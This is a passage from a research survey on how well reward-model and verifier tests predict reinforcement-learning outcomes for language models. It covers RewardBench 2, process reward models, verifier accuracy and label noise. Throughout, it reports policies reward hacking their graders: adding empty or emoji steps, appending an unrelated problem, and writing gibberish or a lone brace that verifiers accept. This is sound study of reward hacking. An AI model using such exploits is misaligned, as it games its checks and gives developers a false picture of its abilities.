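After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. On-policy and off-policy accuracy had correlations of −0.28 and −0.51 with the true gain. These correlations are negative partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate reward that was designed to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the true gain, at 0.94.

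The correlation between reward variance and true gain was much weaker in the follow-up experiments. Razin and colleagues used a smaller Pythia model and varied the policy's earlier fine-tuning, the stand-in for the true reward and how they rescaled scores. Across these versions, variance still correlated at 0.66 to 0.94 with the proxy gain, but only at 0.26 to 0.41 with the true gain. Variance mainly predicts how fast training will raise the score, and whether quality also rises depends on which answers the reward model scores highly.

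Variance alone was a poor guide to choosing a reward model in a test of four public reward models on six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and its score rose more in training than any other reward model's. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers, at 64% to 68%, against 70% to 76% for the others. It never produced the largest true gain, and for four of the policies it produced the smallest.

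In the same test, RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, was useful, but its ranking did not hold for every policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest RewardBench score, 90.9, and gave the largest true gain for four policies, though for one of them its lead was within the variation between runs. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain, 0.320 against 0.278 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, although it had scored only 74.5 on RewardBench.

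### RewardBench 2 and the effect of lineage

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six subject areas, a reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

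The benchmark predicts reranking well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Benchmark scores correlated with the best-of-16 results at 0.87. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on example answers but not yet with reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried stronger generators, but so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The high correlation therefore applies to a policy with plenty of room to improve.

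The training results were quite different. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They averaged its scores on nine tests, where its average before training was 54.1. The best-of-16 column below uses a different set of tests, so scores in the last two columns can be compared within each column but not between them.

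| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching prompts | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with some labels deliberately flipped | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

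The nine matched reward models differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of each other. A Tulu model trained directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. So the policy and the data may limit the final score, and any decent reward model may be good enough to reach that limit.

Of the 17 reward models, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the best results in reranking but three of the worst in training. One of them scored highest on both the benchmark and best-of-16, yet PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. PPO with a reward model with flipped labels, which scored below chance on the benchmark, reached almost the same score, 54.2.

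Some runs have settings that match closely enough to isolate the effect of the starting model. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, a reward model built on Tulu led to a score of 60.4, while two built on Llama Instruct led to 54.5 and 55.8. Malik and colleagues call this a difference of lineage, meaning the chain of earlier models from which each one was trained. Tulu and Llama Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Differences in prompts had a smaller effect. The two reward models in the last row were trained only on a preference dataset whose prompts differed from those in PPO, and their policies finished one to three points below the plateau.

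These runs show that lineage can matter a great deal, but not why. Low reward variance on Tulu's answers would fit the theory, and so would errors that best-of-16 is too weak to expose, like the one-in-ten-thousand exploit. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

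Other accuracy benchmarks would not have given a better warning. These 17 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues had pairwise correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. The three Llama-based models took the top three places on all of these except the human-preference part of the Frick benchmark.

The correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results is 0.85 over all 17 runs, but it depends heavily on a few bad reward models. It drops to 0.18 without the one that scored 6 on the benchmark, and to −0.54 without all three flipped-label models. Among the nine matched models it is close to zero, at −0.11. Reranking and benchmarks identified the plainly broken reward models but did not help in choosing among the sensible ones.

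### Later results

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, also compared both uses on one policy. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs in which both answers are good by general standards but only one meets a particular user's needs. They used six public reward models to guide a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, through best-of-16 and through PPO with no KL penalty. A larger language model graded the results against each user's criteria.

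Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Six reward models in random order would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The narrow confidence intervals in the paper show how precisely they measured each model's accuracy, but little about the uncertainty in a correlation across six models. Their benchmark still did better than two older personalised test sets, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

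Accuracy on stored pairs can be a poor predictor of how well a reward model trains a policy. Internlm2-1.8b was the least accurate of the six reward models in all three subject areas, and on arts and entertainment it was right only 48.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Yet it came second in both reranking and training, and PPO with it raised the policy's arts score from 0.12 to 0.30. This is probably because the benchmark doesn't cover the kind of answers the policy writes. Gemini 3 Flash, a far stronger model than the policy, wrote the benchmark's answers, so each pair compares two polished answers. To improve a very small policy, a reward model has to tell weak answers from slightly less weak ones.

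Reranking the policy's own answers predicted PPO results much better. The six reward models ranked in almost the same order under best-of-16 and PPO, with a rank correlation of 0.94. RewardBench 2 found the opposite pattern among its sensible reward models, possibly because none of the six models here shared the policy's lineage, so lineage could not give some of them an advantage in PPO that was absent in reranking.

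Reranking results still did not predict which PPO runs would make the policy worse. Best-of-16 reranking improved the policy with all six reward models in all three subject areas, but 7 of the 18 PPO results were worse than the untrained policy. With Internlm2-20b, reranking raised the arts score from 0.123 to 0.150, while PPO cut it to 0.007. The lack of a KL penalty may have made such collapses more likely, and unstable training could explain some of them.

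*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that again points to variance. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for an answer, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Most of the judges were probes, small classifiers that read a frozen language model's internal features and estimate the probability that an answer meets each criterion. For comparison, a generative judge wrote out its verdicts. The researchers measured how well each type of judge agreed with GPT-4o on a fixed bank of science answers, then trained the same policy on each reward and had GPT-4o grade the results. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

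| Judge | Agreement on stored answers (macro-F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Generative judge, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Measured by macro-F1, which gives satisfied and unsatisfied criteria equal weight, the most accurate judge on the stored answers trained the worst policy of the five, and the least accurate trained the second best. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave the policy's answers more saturated rewards during training, which left less variation within each group of answers. They offer this only as a possible explanation. If it is right, the mechanism probably isn't the slow training in the variance theorem, because the runs used group relative policy optimisation, which would have magnified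 slight differences between almost equal scores.

Part of the mismatch may also come from the test itself. Xie and colleagues refitted their main probe on a separate set of 500 answers for training, so the probe they scored on the stored answers was similar but not identical to the one that supplied the reward. The stored answers were also unrepresentative of what a policy produces in training, because half were reference answers and the rest came from one model. When they tested the 1.7-billion probe on answers from two other models, its agreement fell from 0.835 to 0.741.

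In robotics, *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) similarly concluded that reward models' offline scores "only loosely predict RL success". The models judge a robot's progress from video, and the offline tests used 250 recorded attempts by two policies other than the one to be trained. In a cup-stacking task, an existing reward model predicted about 50% progress before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked in the scene. Training on that reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

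### How much the correlations can show

The evidence for reranking is much stronger than the evidence for training because reranking takes so little compute. Malik and colleagues could test 113 reward models by best-of-16 but only 17 by PPO. Ma and colleagues based their training correlations on six reward models, and Razin and colleagues apparently did the same. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The rank correlation between reward variance and true gain in the main Pythia experiment was below that, at 0.71, so much of the support for even the best-known result on reward variance comes from theory.

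The experiments also measure success at different points in training. Razin and colleagues' correlations use gains after one epoch, which in their software is half a pass through the prompts, so they mostly reflect how quickly a reward starts to help. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, over a variety of training settings. This is the best policy a team could get if it graded every checkpoint on trusted tests and kept the best one. A reward that helps at first and then ruins the policy would look good by either measure. Reporting the best checkpoint also makes bad rewards look more alike, because an early checkpoint will usually be close to the initial policy. This may be why training with a reward model that scored below chance still gave a result of 54.2.

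Most of these studies also use a proxy for the true reward. In the Pythia experiments the proxy is another reward model, ArmoRM, so the results miss any quality that ArmoRM doesn't measure. GPT-4o both labelled the data for the rubric probes and graded the final policies, so a policy could learn GPT-4o's errors through the probes and be graded higher for them. In a blind comparison by Xie and colleagues, people preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion probe to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions. This confirms that training helped, but doesn't show that the 1.7-billion probe trains a policy better than the 8-billion one. The nine tests in the RewardBench 2 experiments are more independent of the reward models, but they measure specific skills and could miss other improvements from a reward model trained on general preferences.

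A tester can measure reward variance before training without any labels. The procedure from the Pythia experiments uses only 5,000 answers from the initial policy to measure how much of a reward's spread lies between answers to the same prompt. On-policy accuracy takes more work to measure because someone has to judge those answers. The two measurements are most useful together, since RM-Gemma-2B would have passed a test of variance alone, and testing only accuracy would have missed the problem with the flattened reward.

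## What do verification tests show that reranking does not?

A verification test checks each verdict separately, so it can find errors that reranking ignores or even rewards. Suppose a process reward model rates two solutions by multiplying their step scores. Solution A has a mistake in its second step but still reaches the right answer. Solution B is correct until a mistake in its last step produces a wrong answer. A strict model gives A's four steps 0.95, 0.2, 0.95 and 0.95, a product of 0.17, and B's steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3, a product of 0.26. It picks B and fails the reranking test because B's answer is wrong. A lenient model misses A's mistake, gives that step 0.9, rates A at 0.77 and passes by picking it. The lenient model does better on the reranking test, although the strict one would do better on a step-level test.

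### Right answers reached by flawed steps

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team ran into this conflict. The team trained process reward models on step labels from human graders (the PRM800K dataset), from a large language model that judged each step, and from Monte Carlo estimation. In Monte Carlo estimation, another model completes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. These labels need no human graders, but they are noisy because the other model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

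The team then tested the process reward models in two ways. In best-of-8 reranking, each model chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. In step-level verification, each model had to find the first wrong step, or confirm that there was none, in 3,400 solutions from ProcessBench that human experts had labeled. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on those without one, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

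| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human graders | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the last three models in opposite orders, but those models differ by only one point in reranking, compared with 16 points on ProcessBench. None of the four models beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. The results are strong evidence that reranking barely distinguishes these models, so they only weakly support the claim that Monte Carlo labels are better for reranking.

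The same pattern is clearer in two larger models. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model, scored 68.9 in best-of-8, and the team's process reward model of the same size scored 69.3. On ProcessBench, the outcome model scored 38.9 and the process model 78.3. A developer who only needs to pick among eight answers could use either one, but only the process model is good at finding mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the inflated reranking scores to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. They checked solutions by hand and found many of this kind, with more on harder problems. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Process reward models that other groups had released, or that the team had trained on public data, located the mistake in 4% to 38% of them, averaged over four problem sets. The team's new models located it in 54% and 58%.

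They also argue that tuning for best-of-N produces process reward models that mostly score final answers. When reranking multiplies step scores or takes the minimum, the lowest-scoring step has the most influence. In four public models, that was the last step in more than 40% of solutions, and the last step usually states the answer. But tuning for best-of-N may not be the only cause. Two of the four models were trained on labels for whole answers, and another on Monte Carlo labels, which measure the chance of reaching the right answer. Models trained on such labels would tend to score final answers even if nobody had tested them by reranking.

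Zhang and colleagues recommend using a step-level test such as ProcessBench alongside best-of-N. They also cleaned their data by keeping only solutions in which the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting model was about as good on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their comparison involved no reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether step-level tests predict the results of training better than reranking does.

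### Process reward models as training rewards

A type of reward that helps at reranking can ruin training. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that used PPO to train a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths questions. Every run rewarded correct final answers, and some added a learned reward. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Rewarding correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%, and adding an outcome reward model made no difference. Adding a process reward model cut accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The policy had learned to write many short steps, some just a word or an emoji.

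Part of the explanation is that reranking and PPO combine step scores differently. Reranking usually multiplies them, so an extra step can only lower a solution's total. PPO adds them, so any extra step with a positive score raises the total. In these runs, a correct answer earned five points and each step earned up to one, so six empty steps scoring 0.9 each added more reward than a correct answer. Even a step that read "Step nothing" added 0.13. High accuracy on ProcessBench would not rule out this exploit, because ProcessBench tests whether a model can find mistakes, and a pointless step may contain none.

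Gao, Xu and colleagues removed the exploit by changing how the scores entered the reward. They capped each step's score at zero, so that steps could lose points but not gain them. Then they subtracted the next step's score from each step's score, so that almost everything cancels in the total, however many steps there are. With both changes, accuracy reached 31.4%, slightly higher than with rewards for correct answers alone.

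The outcome reward's lack of effect is relevant to the drift that Zhang and colleagues describe, because a process reward model that mostly grades the final answer may add little when training already uses an answer key.

In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the same verifier produced either a collapse or a strong policy, depending on the format rules. Its verifiers, trained to work without an answer key, judge each step and then state whether the whole solution is correct. The basic form of policy training used only that final verdict. One version of the verifier also wrote an explanation before judging each step. Without rules on answer format, both versions were giving perfect rewards within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition problems fell almost to zero. The policy would attempt the question and then append an unrelated problem it could solve, and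 the verifier would grade the appended problem.

The team then required a single marked answer with nothing after it. Under this rule, a policy trained with the verifier that wrote explanations averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with the answer key. The verifier's ProcessBench score was 65.7 both before and after the rule was added, so the score could not have predicted the different results.

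The version without explanations also scored higher on ProcessBench, at 67.5, but it trained the weaker policy. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, that policy solved about 40% of the benchmark problems, compared with 45% for the policy trained with explanations and 41% for the one trained on the answer key.

Using the individual step verdicts created more exploits. When the share of steps marked correct made up 40% of the reward, the policy learned to split simple calculations into many steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later. If one step is wrong, using 39 steps instead of 19 roughly halves the penalty. Another formula divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Each exploit depended on the reward formula as well as the verifier, so testing the verifier alone could not have found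 it.

Reranking and training also gave different results on tasks that involve acting in an environment. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used ALFWorld, a text-based game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Using a process reward model to choose among 16 possible actions at each turn improved every policy in the experiment, raising one policy's task completion rate from 73.9% to 84.3%. But in a run that trained a policy on such a model for more than 400 steps, the success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation data kept rising.

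Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping disagreement between them would give a warning, but all their scores rose together. Validation data can show that a policy has memorised its training tasks, but it doesn't help when the policy has learned to act in ways that the reward model misjudges whatever the task.

### A more accurate verifier that the policy hacked

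*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested more directly whether verification accuracy carries over to training, using verifiers that do have an answer key. The researchers collected 8,000 answers to maths questions and had GPT-4o label whether each matched the key. Human graders agreed closely with a sample of these labels. When rule-based checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but on the hardest dataset they rejected about 22% of correct answers. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck every rejected answer, and they fine-tuned a version of that model to improve its accuracy.

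In the table below, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the model accepted. Both are calculated only on answers that the rules had rejected. The next two columns give results for fake answers, and the last column compares the training reward with grades from GPT-4o, which served as an oracle.

| Second-opinion model | Precision | Recall | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Reward during training |
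|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model without fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | Stayed close to the oracle |
| Fine-tuned version | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Left the oracle at about 450 training steps |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | Stayed close to the oracle |

Fine-tuning improved the verifier's precision and recall, but only the fine-tuned version led to reward hacking. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade them. The verifier's reward rose sharply after about 450 training steps, and GPT-4o's grades fell steeply towards the end of training. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, barely above the 55.0% from rules alone. Using the model without fine-tuning gave 57.3%.

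The static results did not indicate this. About 17% of the answers in the test were right, so the precision and recall figures imply that both versions accepted between 4% and 5% of the wrong ones. But those wrong answers were genuine attempts at the questions, unlike the lone brace and the gibberish that the policy learned to write.

After finding these exploits, the researchers made 13 kinds of fake answer and tested them on a range of verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted one kind 78% of the time. The xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, rejected almost all the fakes. The version with half a billion parameters did as well as the 3-billion one, so size doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained a policy with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's grades. But resistance to hacking doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Gupta and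 Joshi point out that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker, but improved on it by only 0.8 points as a training reward.

The fake answers predicted exploitation better than static accuracy did, but not reliably. The model without fine-tuning accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned version, yet the policy never exploited it. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. If so, the model might fail with a stronger policy, and the clean training run is weak evidence that the model is safe.

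### Evidence that better verification helps

Accuracy still matters despite these failures. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with rubrics as the reward. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the verifier that decided whether an answer met each criterion. Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models. They used the initial policy's answers to 1,000 training questions in each subject, so the test closely matched the start of training.

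During training, they took a checkpoint every 25 steps and looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The last column below gives the share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected, weighted by each criterion's importance.

| Subject and verifier | Agreement with panel | Criteria wrongly credited | New credits that the panel rejected |
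|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting value in the last column can be high without any hacking. If a verifier newly credits ten criteria in a hundred, six correctly and four by mistake, then 40% of the new credits are wrong, although the mistakes affect only 4% of all criteria. Some of those mistakes will be random changes of verdict. The rise during training is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the weaker verifier. Repeating the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the same pattern.

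Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, confirmed that the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, harmed training. The medical policy trained with it peaked at 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

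The experiment compared only two verifiers, so it can't show how much agreement is enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. So static accuracy, like the reward-model benchmarks, may identify poor verifiers without helping much to choose among good ones.

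Even a verifier that applies the rubric well can train a worse policy if the rubric leaves something out. Judges preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier to the initial policy when they had the rubric, but preferred the initial policy when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the answers changed this way because the rubrics mainly reward what an answer includes. A verification test checks verdicts against the rubric, so it can't detect a requirement that the rubric omits.

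*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) examines calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. A reward is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. The paper compares two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One had an extra component trained to choose between options, and the other used the model's ordinary next-word probabilities. Neither had an answer key. The researchers fitted both to 1,024 labelled maths answers from Frick and colleagues' published pool, then left them unchanged while Qwen3-1.7B trained on their scores.

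Calibration error is the average gap between a judge's stated probability and the true share of correct answers. On the stored maths answers used for the fit, it was 0.048 for the judge with the extra component and 0.062 for the ordinary one. On the 25,600 answers that each policy wrote during training, it was 0.074 and 0.141. The two judges were therefore similar on stored answers but differed much more on the policies' own. The judge with the extra component scored answers slightly too low on average, by about the same amount throughout training.

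Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. On the MATH500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the better-calibrated judge and to 75.5% with the ordinary one, but the difference between the two judges was within the noise. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%. One reason may be that in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge could contribute little.

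The judge's good calibration also depended on the mix of problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the initial policy usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The main runs lasted 100 training steps, with one run for each reward, and the judge is a product of the authors' company. The policy in *From Accuracy to Robustness* didn't start hacking its verifier until about 450 training steps, so the absence of hacking after 100 steps is only modest evidence of safety.

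### Verdicts on a policy that keeps changing

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi stress that nearly all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of answers, whereas a policy's answers change as it trains. They report that a verifier's true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger. This means the verifier went from accepting about a third of wrong answers to more than four fifths.

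A fall of that size could leave the verifier's overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose a policy gets 30% of its answers right early in training and 80% later, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones at both points. With the survey's two true-negative rates, overall accuracy is 75% both times, because later there are fewer wrong answers to misjudge. But the gap between the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which the policy learns from, shrinks from 58 percentage points to 7.

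The figure comes from research that did not involve reinforcement learning. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to write and to verify answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The verifiers had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. For each question, the researchers selected eight answers from each writer, half of them wrong where possible. Verifiers rejected a far smaller share of the wrong answers when the writer was a stronger model, much as Iyengar found on coding benchmarks. They accepted only a slightly larger share of the stronger writers' right answers.

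Stronger models' mistakes seem to be harder to spot, and this is probably not because those models fail mainly on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a question's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers caught. Difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers recognised right answers.

In reranking, a verifier looks more useful when it filters a weaker model's answers. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 76%. A developer who tests a verifier on a small model may therefore overestimate how much it will help a stronger one.

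The decline could be smaller or larger when a single policy is trained than in this comparison of different models. A few hundred training steps may change a policy much less than replacing a small model with a large one. But training, unlike a change of model, favours whatever mistakes the verifier accepts.

Verifiers with an answer key may decline in the same way, but Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis. *From Accuracy to Robustness* offers some support, though its evidence concerns false negatives. A rule-based checker recognised only 92% of the correct answers from stronger reasoning models, well below its rate for weaker models.

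According to the survey, there was no known direct measurement of how often a changing policy triggers exploitable false positives. A month after the survey appeared, Agnihotri and Kapoor reported a related measurement from their run on hard problems, in which the judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout. That run lasted only 50 training steps and showed no hacking, so it shows little about what happens once a policy has found an exploit. Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to report false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, but a tester can measure only the starting rates before training.

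## Can label noise be found before training, and how much does it matter?

A tester can estimate a verifier's error rates before training, but the rates alone don't determine how much harm the errors will do. In one set of arithmetic experiments, random errors mostly just slowed learning, while a verifier that accepted every answer containing the word "python" left the policy less than 1% accurate. A policy can learn to exploit an error only if the error repeats, so a tester needs to know whether errors repeat as well as how common they are.

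### Errors that repeat and errors that average out

People use "label noise" for three different faults. A preference dataset can contain flipped labels, which mark the worse answer as the preferred one. An answer key can be wrong. A verifier can also err at random on each call, as a language-model judge may do when it samples its verdicts.

Verifier errors tend to average out when they are random on each call. If a verifier flips 20% of its verdicts independently, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, 0.8 points against 0.2. If it instead misjudges 20% of answers and gives the same answer the same verdict every time, a fifth of the wrong answers earn a full point on every attempt, and the policy can learn to produce one of them consistently. A wrong answer key also causes the same error every time, but only on its own question.

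When a reward model learns from flipped preference labels, the errors become repeatable. Even if the labeller made mistakes at random, the trained model is a fixed function that gives the same answer the same wrong score every time.

Running a verifier twice on the same answers shows how much of its noise is random, and it takes no labels. If each verdict flips independently 10% of the time, the two runs disagree on 18% of answers. A rule-based checker normally gives the same verdict both times, so all its errors are repeatable.

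### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and a share e of the labels get flipped at random. The record favours A if the person chose A and the label survived, or if the person chose B and the label flipped:

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

As long as e is below 0.5, P′ rises with P, so every pair keeps its order but the margin shrinks. With e = 0.2, a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), so the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

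When 20% of labels are flipped, large gaps in log-odds shrink the most. A preference of 0.60 becomes 0.56 and its gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while a preference of 0.99 becomes 0.79 and its gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35. No recorded gap can exceed 1.39, however much better one answer is. The shrunken gaps no longer add up across three or more answers, so a Bradley–Terry model can't fit them exactly, but the fitted scores still rank the answers correctly if the data compare every pair equally often.

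With enough data, the flipped labels don't change which answers best-of-N reranking picks. But they shrink the gaps between rewards, which can slow policy training, as happened with the flattened reward in the Pythia experiments.

Because real datasets are limited, flipped labels do change how a reward model ranks some answers. Suppose the model learns each kind of contrast between answers from five labelled pairs and follows the majority. If one side is truly preferred 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time with clean labels and 11% of the time when 20% of labels are flipped. Over 1,000 such contrasts, the model learns about 114 backwards instead of about 9. If the model were used only to rerank a few ordinary samples, these errors would appear as a modest loss of accuracy. But a policy trained against it could move towards the backwards preferences that raise its score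 the most.

### Youden's J and the direction of learning

For accept-or-reject rewards with random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reduce the question to a single number, Youden's J. It is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, t, minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, f:

J = t − f

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores correctness has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

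The sign of J decides the direction of learning because group relative policy optimisation compares each answer with the group average. If the policy gets a question right with probability p, the average reward is f + pJ. A right answer earns t on average, which is (1 − p)J above that level, and a wrong answer earns f, which is pJ below it. Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives

average advantage of right answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J/σ

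Since σ is positive, right answers gain probability when J is positive and lose it when J is negative. For a question that the policy gets right 25% of the time, a perfect verifier produces a gap of 2.31, while a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 produces a gap of 1.21. Learning is slower with the second verifier, but right answers still gain probability. If f rises to 0.95, J falls to −0.05 and right answers lose probability.

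Rad and colleagues go on to derive how the share of wrong answers, w, changes over time:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, w falls towards zero from any starting point at which the policy is sometimes right. Noise therefore changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, which they call "rate, not fate". They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with added flips, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

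Training runs are finite, so slower learning still means a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy in these experiments was 20.8% with a clean verifier. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

In the formula, false positives and false negatives change σ differently, which is one reason their effects can differ at equal J. For example, a verifier with t = 0.4 and f = 0.1 has the same J, 0.3, as one with t = 0.9 and f = 0.6. On a question that the policy gets right 10% of the time, J/σ is 0.89 for the first verifier, which has many false negatives, and 0.62 for the second, which has many false positives. At 90% accuracy the two values swap. False positives therefore slow learning more on hard questions and false negatives slow it more on easy ones, so experiments at different levels of difficulty could give opposite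 results about which is worse.

All this assumes that the verifier accepts all right answers at one rate and all wrong answers at another. Wrong answer keys break that assumption. If 10% of the keys are wrong, J averaged over the dataset may be close to 0.9. But on a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts whichever wrong answer matches the key, so J for that question is zero or negative.

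### Experiments with added noise

Several papers have added noise on purpose, and their results differ. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found small losses, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found large ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found both, depending on the type of error. The table also includes results from Hou's *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026). All five papers used group relative policy optimisation or a close variant.

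| Study | Policy and task | Noise | Effect on the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
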